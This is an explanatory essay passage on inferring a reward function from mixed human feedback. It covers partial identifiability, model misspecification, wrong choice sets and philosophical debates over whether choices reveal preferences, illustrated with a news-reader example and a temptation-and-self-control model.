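The experiment by Metz, Geiszl and colleagues covers more kinds of feedback than the others. They used ten simulated tasks, including running, walking, driving and pushing an object, and six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons between descriptions. A computer generated all the feedback, about 10,000 examples of each kind per dataset. They trained a separate reward model on each kind, then trained an agent on the average of the six models' scores.

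On HalfCheetah, a running task, the average did as well as the best single kind of feedback. On Walker2d, a walking task, it did no better than a typical single kind, and sometimes worse. Giving more weight to the more certain reward models did not reliably solve the problem. Early tests suggested that a few well-chosen kinds might work better than all six.

These results do not directly test Jeon and colleagues' formula, because they come from averaging the scores of trained reward models rather than fitting one reward function to all the signals, with a separate beta for each. They still show that adding more kinds of feedback can fail to help, even when all the feedback comes from the same task and contains no deliberate errors.

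Descriptions and comparisons between descriptions were generally the most effective kinds of data, but this is weak evidence about written instructions. In this experiment, a description was a number giving the average true reward for a group of similar situations. No person could supply 10,000 such numbers, and a written instruction such as "keep it brief" is far less precise.

Metz and colleagues also found that a reward model could produce good behaviour without resembling the true reward function. On one task, agents came close to expert performance with reward models that had a low correlation with the true reward, while on another, agents performed poorly despite a high correlation. An agent's success is therefore weak evidence that a reward model learned from a mixture of feedback matches what someone wants.

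None of these experiments on mixed feedback used text, where gains have so far been harder to find. In LiteraryTaste, adding survey answers to readers' choices brought no gain. In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, Claude usually followed a person's prompt when it conflicted with their earlier choices, even though the choices were right more often. Claude was in effect weighting the two sources, but with no stated beta that a developer could check or correct.

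## Whether the three kinds measure the same thing

A developer can combine a click, a sentence and a ranking in one formula without knowing whether they measure the same thing. The formula doesn't settle whether these sources determine the same reward function, or whether a system should serve the preference that each one measures. Mathematical work has answered much of the first question. Economists and philosophers still disagree about the second, and better estimates would not end that disagreement.

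### What unlimited data would leave open

Several reward functions can fit the same data equally well, however much data there is, which is called partial identifiability. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which changes to a reward function would leave each kind of data unchanged. They assumed that people's choices follow the model exactly and that the analyst knows beta, so the only ambiguity left is the kind that more data cannot remove.

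Suppose a user can skip a headline or open a summary, and from the summary can either stop or go on to the full report. Here are two reward functions for these steps:

| Step | Function A | Function B |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the headline | 0 | 0 |
| Open the summary | 1 | 6 |
| Stop after the summary | 0 | −5 |
| Go on to the full report | 2 | −3 |

Function B adds 5 for opening the summary and subtracts 5 for leaving it. A complete visit therefore has the same total under both functions: 0 for skipping, 1 for stopping at the summary and 3 for reading the full report. Once the summary is open, reading on earns 2 more than stopping under both functions. The user would behave identically under A and B, so nobody could tell from a record of visits which function applies. Researchers call this way of moving reward between steps potential shaping.

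Asking the user to compare parts of visits would help tell A and B apart, but asking about complete visits would not, since the totals are the same under both. If beta is 1, a user choosing between only opening a summary and doing nothing would pick the summary 73% of the time under A and 99.8% under B.

| Data | Changes to the reward function that leave the data the same |
|---|---|
| Behaviour of a perfect chooser | Any change that keeps the same actions best in every situation |
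| Behaviour under the logit rule | Moving reward between steps; moving reward between the possible results of one action while keeping its average |
| Noisy comparisons of complete visits | Moving reward between steps; adding the same amount to every visit |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of visits | None, for steps that can actually occur |
| Noiseless comparisons of parts of visits | Multiplying all rewards by a positive number; in some settings, any change that keeps zero at zero and the single steps in the same order |

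Noisy comparisons provide more information than noiseless ones because, under the logit rule, how often people choose the worse option shows how much less they value it. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends on errors that follow the logit rule exactly and on many judgments of every pair, which developers rarely collect.

The same analysis covers numerical scores but not sentences. If a user could score every complete visit exactly, an analyst would know everything about the reward except how it divides between steps. With a sentence, what remains unknown depends on the grounding function. For instance, "Keep it brief" doesn't help an analyst rank summaries that are all brief.

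### When the ambiguity does harm

Functions A and B recommend the same visits, so training an assistant on either produces the same behaviour. Skalse and colleagues show that this is true of most data sources as long as the assistant works in the environment where the developer collected the data. The exception is noiseless comparisons, which can lead to the wrong behaviour whenever results are uncertain.

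Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 for short, medium and long summaries rank them in the same order as rewards of 100, 2 and 1. But suppose the assistant can either write a medium summary reliably or try a method that yields a short one 10% of the time and a long one otherwise. The risky method averages 1.2 under the first set of rewards, which is worse than the 2 for a medium summary, and 10.9 under the second, which is far better. Even if a user compared the summaries without error, the developer couldn't use those comparisons to choose between the two policies.

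Many more sources leave the value of an action uncertain when the environment changes. Suppose a "surprise me" button shows a news story or a joke with equal probability, and a user's behaviour implies that pressing it is worth 2 on average. The story might be worth 4 and the joke 0, or the other way round. If a new version of the button shows news 90% of the time, pressing it is worth 3.6 in the first case and 0.4 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, when the reward depends on the result of each action, as it does here, the old data place no limit on the average reward of actions whose results have changed.

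Combining two sources of preference data reduces ambiguity about what a user wants if each rules out possibilities that the other doesn't. But in a fixed environment, most sources leave similar possibilities open, so watching a user in a second app may help more than asking them about their preferences in a second way.

If the assumptions about a source of preference data are right, the true reward function is among those that fit the data. A user's clicks and rankings may therefore fit different sets of reward functions, but the sets must overlap. If no reward function fits both, either the analyst is wrong about how the user clicks or ranks, or the user has no single reward function. Either could explain the gaps researchers have measured between choices and statements.

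### Wrong models of behaviour

Real people do not follow the logit rule exactly. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) studied how far a person can depart from the analyst's model before the analyst draws a wrong conclusion. The limit depends on how much the analyst wants to know.

The logit rule can identify the best action whatever the pattern of people's errors, provided that people take every action sometimes and the best one most often. Suppose a user likes short summaries best and long ones least, but picks short, medium and long summaries 60%, 10% and 30% of the time because the long ones appear at the top of the screen. A logit model will wrongly rank long above medium, but it will still put short first. If the analyst needs the full ranking of policies, the logit rule tolerates only a wrong beta, which can still do harm when the analyst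 combines several sources. A model that assumes perfect choice tolerates no mistake.

This tolerance does not extend to strong habits. If someone usually does what they would rather not do, the condition that the best action must be the most frequent fails, and the logit rule then gets the best action wrong too.

Neither model tolerates a wrong discount rate (the rate at which a reward loses value for arriving later) or a wrong account of what each action leads to. In 2022 Skalse and Abate required the inferred and true reward functions to agree exactly on which policies are best, but they supposed that a small mistake about the discount rate would lead to a similar reward function. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they found that it might not. They used a distance that is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies alike and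 1 when they rank them in opposite ways. This distance can be around 0.5 however small the mistake is.

This can happen in the headline example. Suppose function C adds 5,000 points for opening a summary and subtracts 5,000 for leaving it. If later rewards count as much as immediate ones, C fits the user's visits as well as A does. But if the user discounts each later step by 1%, the penalty for leaving counts as only 4,950 points when the user is deciding whether to open the summary. Every summary then looks 50 points better than it is, which is far more than the real differences of 1 to 3 points.

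A sensible analyst would never choose function C, because a step is hardly ever worth thousands of times more than the whole visit. Skalse and Abate agree that limiting the candidate reward functions might avoid some of these results, but the limit must not exclude the true one.

They also prove that two people can behave almost identically and yet have nearly opposite reward functions. This can happen when neither person cares much. A user who opens 50.1% of summaries and one who opens 49.9% have opposite preferences, and an analyst could easily confuse them. The confusion would do either user little harm, but the distance measure ignores how strongly people care. These theorems describe worst cases and don't estimate typical errors. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found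 that wrong models can cause large errors but that the errors shrink as the models improve.

### Wrong choice sets

An annotator who compares two responses sees both, but when someone clicks on or buys something, the analyst has to guess which options the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed a cheaper, larger bag in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

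The researchers tested the effect of such mistakes with simulated people who had to cross a grid containing lava. Each simulated person demonstrated the best path among those they had considered, and the robot inferred their reward function while assuming they had considered a different set. The loss is how much less reward the robot earned than a robot that knew the right set. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 2.

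| Had the person considered the best path? | The robot's assumed set | Average loss over 24 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly different | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.23 |
| No | Partly different | 2.06 |

The typical loss was zero in every row, so a few very large losses account for the high averages. The largest loss, 24.7, occurred in the kind of case where the person's path was the worst in the robot's assumed set. The robot then infers that the person wanted the longest path with the most lava, the opposite of the truth.

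Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming a large choice set. This helped slightly when the person had considered the best path, but it would not help the shopper, because the robot's mistake there was to include a bag the shopper had not seen. So the advice is safe only where people probably know about their best option. The simulated people also chose perfectly from randomly generated sets, so the results do not measure how often real people would cause such errors.

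### Whether choosing is preferring

Even if an analyst overcomes all these difficulties and finds the reward function behind a user's choices, an assistant might be wrong to optimize for it. Suppose a user tells an assistant that they want to read less news, and ranks a home screen without headlines above one with headlines. The assistant keeps the headlines for now, and the user opens the news on 22 of the next 30 mornings.

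Some economists would say that this user prefers to read the news. Gul and Pesendorfer (2008), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, treat preference as a description of choice, not a mental state that causes it. Economic models predict choices, so on this view only choices can confirm or refute them. The position also has moral appeal, because an analyst who overrules people's choices in the name of their true preferences may be imposing the analyst's own preferences instead.

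Critics reply that nobody can describe a choice without knowing what the person believed. The philosopher Daniel Hausman (not the economist who attacked contingent valuation) gives the example of Romeo, who takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead. His choice does not reveal that he would rather die than live with her. Hausman defines a preference as a person's overall comparison of two options, taking account of everything they consider relevant. A preference leads to a choice only in combination with beliefs.

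Thoma (2021), in *In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory*, accepts part of this criticism. She agrees that economists need to know something about people's beliefs to say which options they chose between. But once economists have described the options this way, they can still define preference by what people choose. Romeo believed he was choosing between death and life without Juliet, and his choice reveals how he ranked those two. This is a good answer to the problem of belief, but it means a record of clicks is not enough by itself, because it does not include how the options looked to the user.

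Amartya Sen's objection is that choices also reflect norms. Someone at dinner may decline the last apple in a bowl out of politeness but take one if there are two. The choices look inconsistent, because a second apple should not make taking one more attractive than taking none. Yet the person is clear about what they want and about good manners. Sen also describes commitment, which is knowingly acting against one's own welfare, for instance to keep a promise. Sen treats commitment as separate from preference, whereas Hausman counts it among the considerations that make up an overall comparison.

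These objections also apply to statements and rankings, which beliefs and social norms can shape as easily as they shape actions. The user may have asked for less news because they believe news causes anxiety, or because their friends have all given it up.

### What an assistant could serve

*How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) treats choices as evidence but lists five conditions under which they are likely to differ from a person's interests: the choice is passive, the options are complex, the person has little experience of them, a third party is marketing something, or the benefits and drawbacks come at different times. At least three of these apply to the news reader. The headlines appear without the reader asking for them, editors write them to attract clicks, and the reader enjoys the story before regretting the lost hour. The reader may also lack experience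 of the alternative, having never tried a month without news.

Philosophers of AI have divided the possible targets more finely. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things that a system might follow. Applied to the news reader, they lead to different behaviour and call for different data:

| Target | What the assistant would do | Most direct evidence |
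|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Hide the headlines when told to, and show them when told to | Statements |
| Intentions | Cut idle browsing but still pass on a flood warning | Statements and their context |
| Revealed preferences | Put the news at the top of the screen | Actions |
| Ideal preferences | Do what the user would want if informed and rational | None of the three kinds |
| Interests | Do what is good for the user, such as protecting their sleep | None of the three kinds |
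| Values | Do what is morally right, as the user or society defines it | Written principles and judgments |

An analyst has to infer ideal preferences and interests, whichever kind of data they use. A statement seems closer to an ideal preference than a click does, because people usually think before stating what they want, but an uninformed person can sincerely ask for something they would later regret.

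*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that the word "preference" obscures such differences, because it can mean a disposition to choose something, a liking for it, or a judgment that it is better all things considered. The news reader is disposed to choose the news, may or may not enjoy it, and judges that they should read less.

Rankings by paid annotators often measure a third thing, which is how well a response meets a standard. Developers ask which response is more helpful or follows the instructions better, and annotators can answer without wanting either response. Someone who dislikes poetry can still say which of two sonnets keeps to the metre. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these judgments of "goodness-of-a-kind" and conclude that RLHF already trains systems to meet a standard, although developers describe it as satisfying preferences.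 This seems right for annotators with detailed guidelines, but less convincing for users who pick the response they like for their own task.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that a single reward function always exists. Someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure one without political freedom may be unable to say that either is better or that the two are equally good. A reward function must give each option a number, so it will record either a preference or a tie. Li (2026) reports in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that about half the participants in one pair of experiments made choices that did not fit standard models of rational preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite the same experiments as evidence that incomplete preferences are real. They accept that one number per option is good enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries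 or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade cost against quality.

For a general assistant, they instead propose targeting the norms that suit its role. A good assistant would admit uncertainty about what the user wants, avoid making hard choices for them, and put the user's values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict. It would also refuse to help the user harm others. People's preferences would still guide it in particular cases, but norms would determine how it used them.

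This proposal explains why an assistant should not simply follow clicks, but someone still has to decide what a good assistant does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society must settle this collectively. People would presumably do so by stating principles and judging examples, so developers would again have to interpret statements and rankings. Different groups may also hold different standards. Li points out that nurses may emphasise care for the whole person while doctors emphasise accurate diagnosis, and that pooling their judgments could hide the difference.

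### The news reader as a test

The one-family view is that clicks, statements and rankings are all evidence about one reward function and differ only in their choice sets, grounding functions and errors. The several-families view is that they measure different things but happen to share some mathematics.

The simplest one-family model gives a poor result for the news reader. Suppose the user either wants news or does not, the preferred option has a reward 1 higher than the other, and the betas are 1 for clicks, 2 for the request and 1.5 for the ranking. Each morning with news adds 1 to the log-odds that the user wants it, and each morning without subtracts 1. The month adds a net 14, while the request and ranking together subtract only 3.5. The resulting odds are about 36,000 to 1 that the user wants the news. The model has to treat the request and the ranking as mistakes, and each further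 month of clicks will raise the odds.

Someone who believes in one family can reply that this model is too simple. The user may want news on the train but not at breakfast, which the analyst can represent by making the reward depend on context. Or the user may open the news because they expect something important, and then the analyst needs to model that belief. Self-control is harder to model, but economists have done it. One of the best-known models is by Gul and Pesendorfer, who also identify preference with choice.

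In *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001), they consider how people choose between menus, meaning sets of options from which they will pick later. Each option x has a value u(x), which guides the person when they can commit in advance, and a temptation v(x). The value of a menu M is

U(M) = max over x in M of [u(x) + v(x)] − max over y in M of v(y)

The person picks the option with the highest u + v, and the last term is the strongest temptation on the menu. Suppose the news reader has these values:

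| Option | u | v | u + v |
|---|---|---|---|
| No news | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| News | 0 | 3 | 3 |

If the home screen shows headlines, the user opens the news, because 3 is more than 2, and the screen is worth 3 − 3 = 0. A screen without headlines is worth 2 − 0 = 2. So the user opens the news when it is there, ranks the screen without it first, and asks for less news. If we add logit errors with a beta of 1, the gap of 1 between the options implies that the user will open the news 73% of the time, or about 22 mornings in 30. The model therefore explains all three signals without treating any of them as a mistake.

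This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks conflicting signals need separate theories. It also lets a strict believer in revealed preference count the user's request, as long as the assistant acts on it, because the user is then choosing a menu. A wish the user mentions in a survey with no consequences would still not count.

But the model succeeds by linking each signal to a different quantity. Clicks depend on u + v, while the request and the ranking of screens depend on what the menu is worth before the user is tempted. Clicks alone could not separate u from v. A second user with a u of 1 for news, a u of 0 for no news and no temptation from either would also open the news on 73% of mornings, but would want to keep the headlines. So the three kinds of data can belong to one mathematical family without measuring the same thing. Kleinberg and colleagues reach a similar position with their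 model of an impulsive self and a considered self, in which time spent on a platform is evidence about both.

The model also does not determine whether the assistant should serve u or u + v. The equations would be the same if v had a name other than "temptation", which suggests u. Someone might argue that the user is interested in politics and asked for less news only because it sounded healthy. A model of requests with an added term for social approval would fit the same month of data. It would help to decide between these accounts if we knew whether the user makes the same request when nobody else will know about it.

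Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest choosing between such models by treating people's errors as a sensible use of limited time and attention. An analyst would then give more weight to decisions that people made after longer thought. For the news reader, a considered change of settings would count for more than an idle tap. This principle is more plausible than preferring the simplest model, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it may avoid the ambiguity between rewards and errors. But it relies on the assumption that reflection brings people closer to what they want, which a defender of spontaneous choice would reject.

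The several-families view can explain why the user's signals conflict, but it needs a rule for handling the conflict. For example, a developer could use the request to set how much news appears and the clicks to choose which stories to show. The view must also explain how the kinds of data are connected, since people's statements help predict their choices. Without that explanation, a developer could not use the user's clicks to work out what "less" means, or notice that a request was insincere. If the rule comes from the norms of a role, the developer must also say which role the system has. A personal assistant, unlike a newspaper's own app, may have a duty to hide the headlines.

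In practice, the two views differ most after the user has made a decision. Suppose the assistant lets the user try both screens for a month, and the user then asks it to keep the headlines off. A developer who treats that decision as evidence will enter it into the model with a high beta. If the user keeps searching for news by hand, enough searches will outweigh the decision, and the assistant will restore the headlines by itself. A developer who thinks people have authority over such settings would have the assistant mention the searches and ask whether the user has changed their mind.
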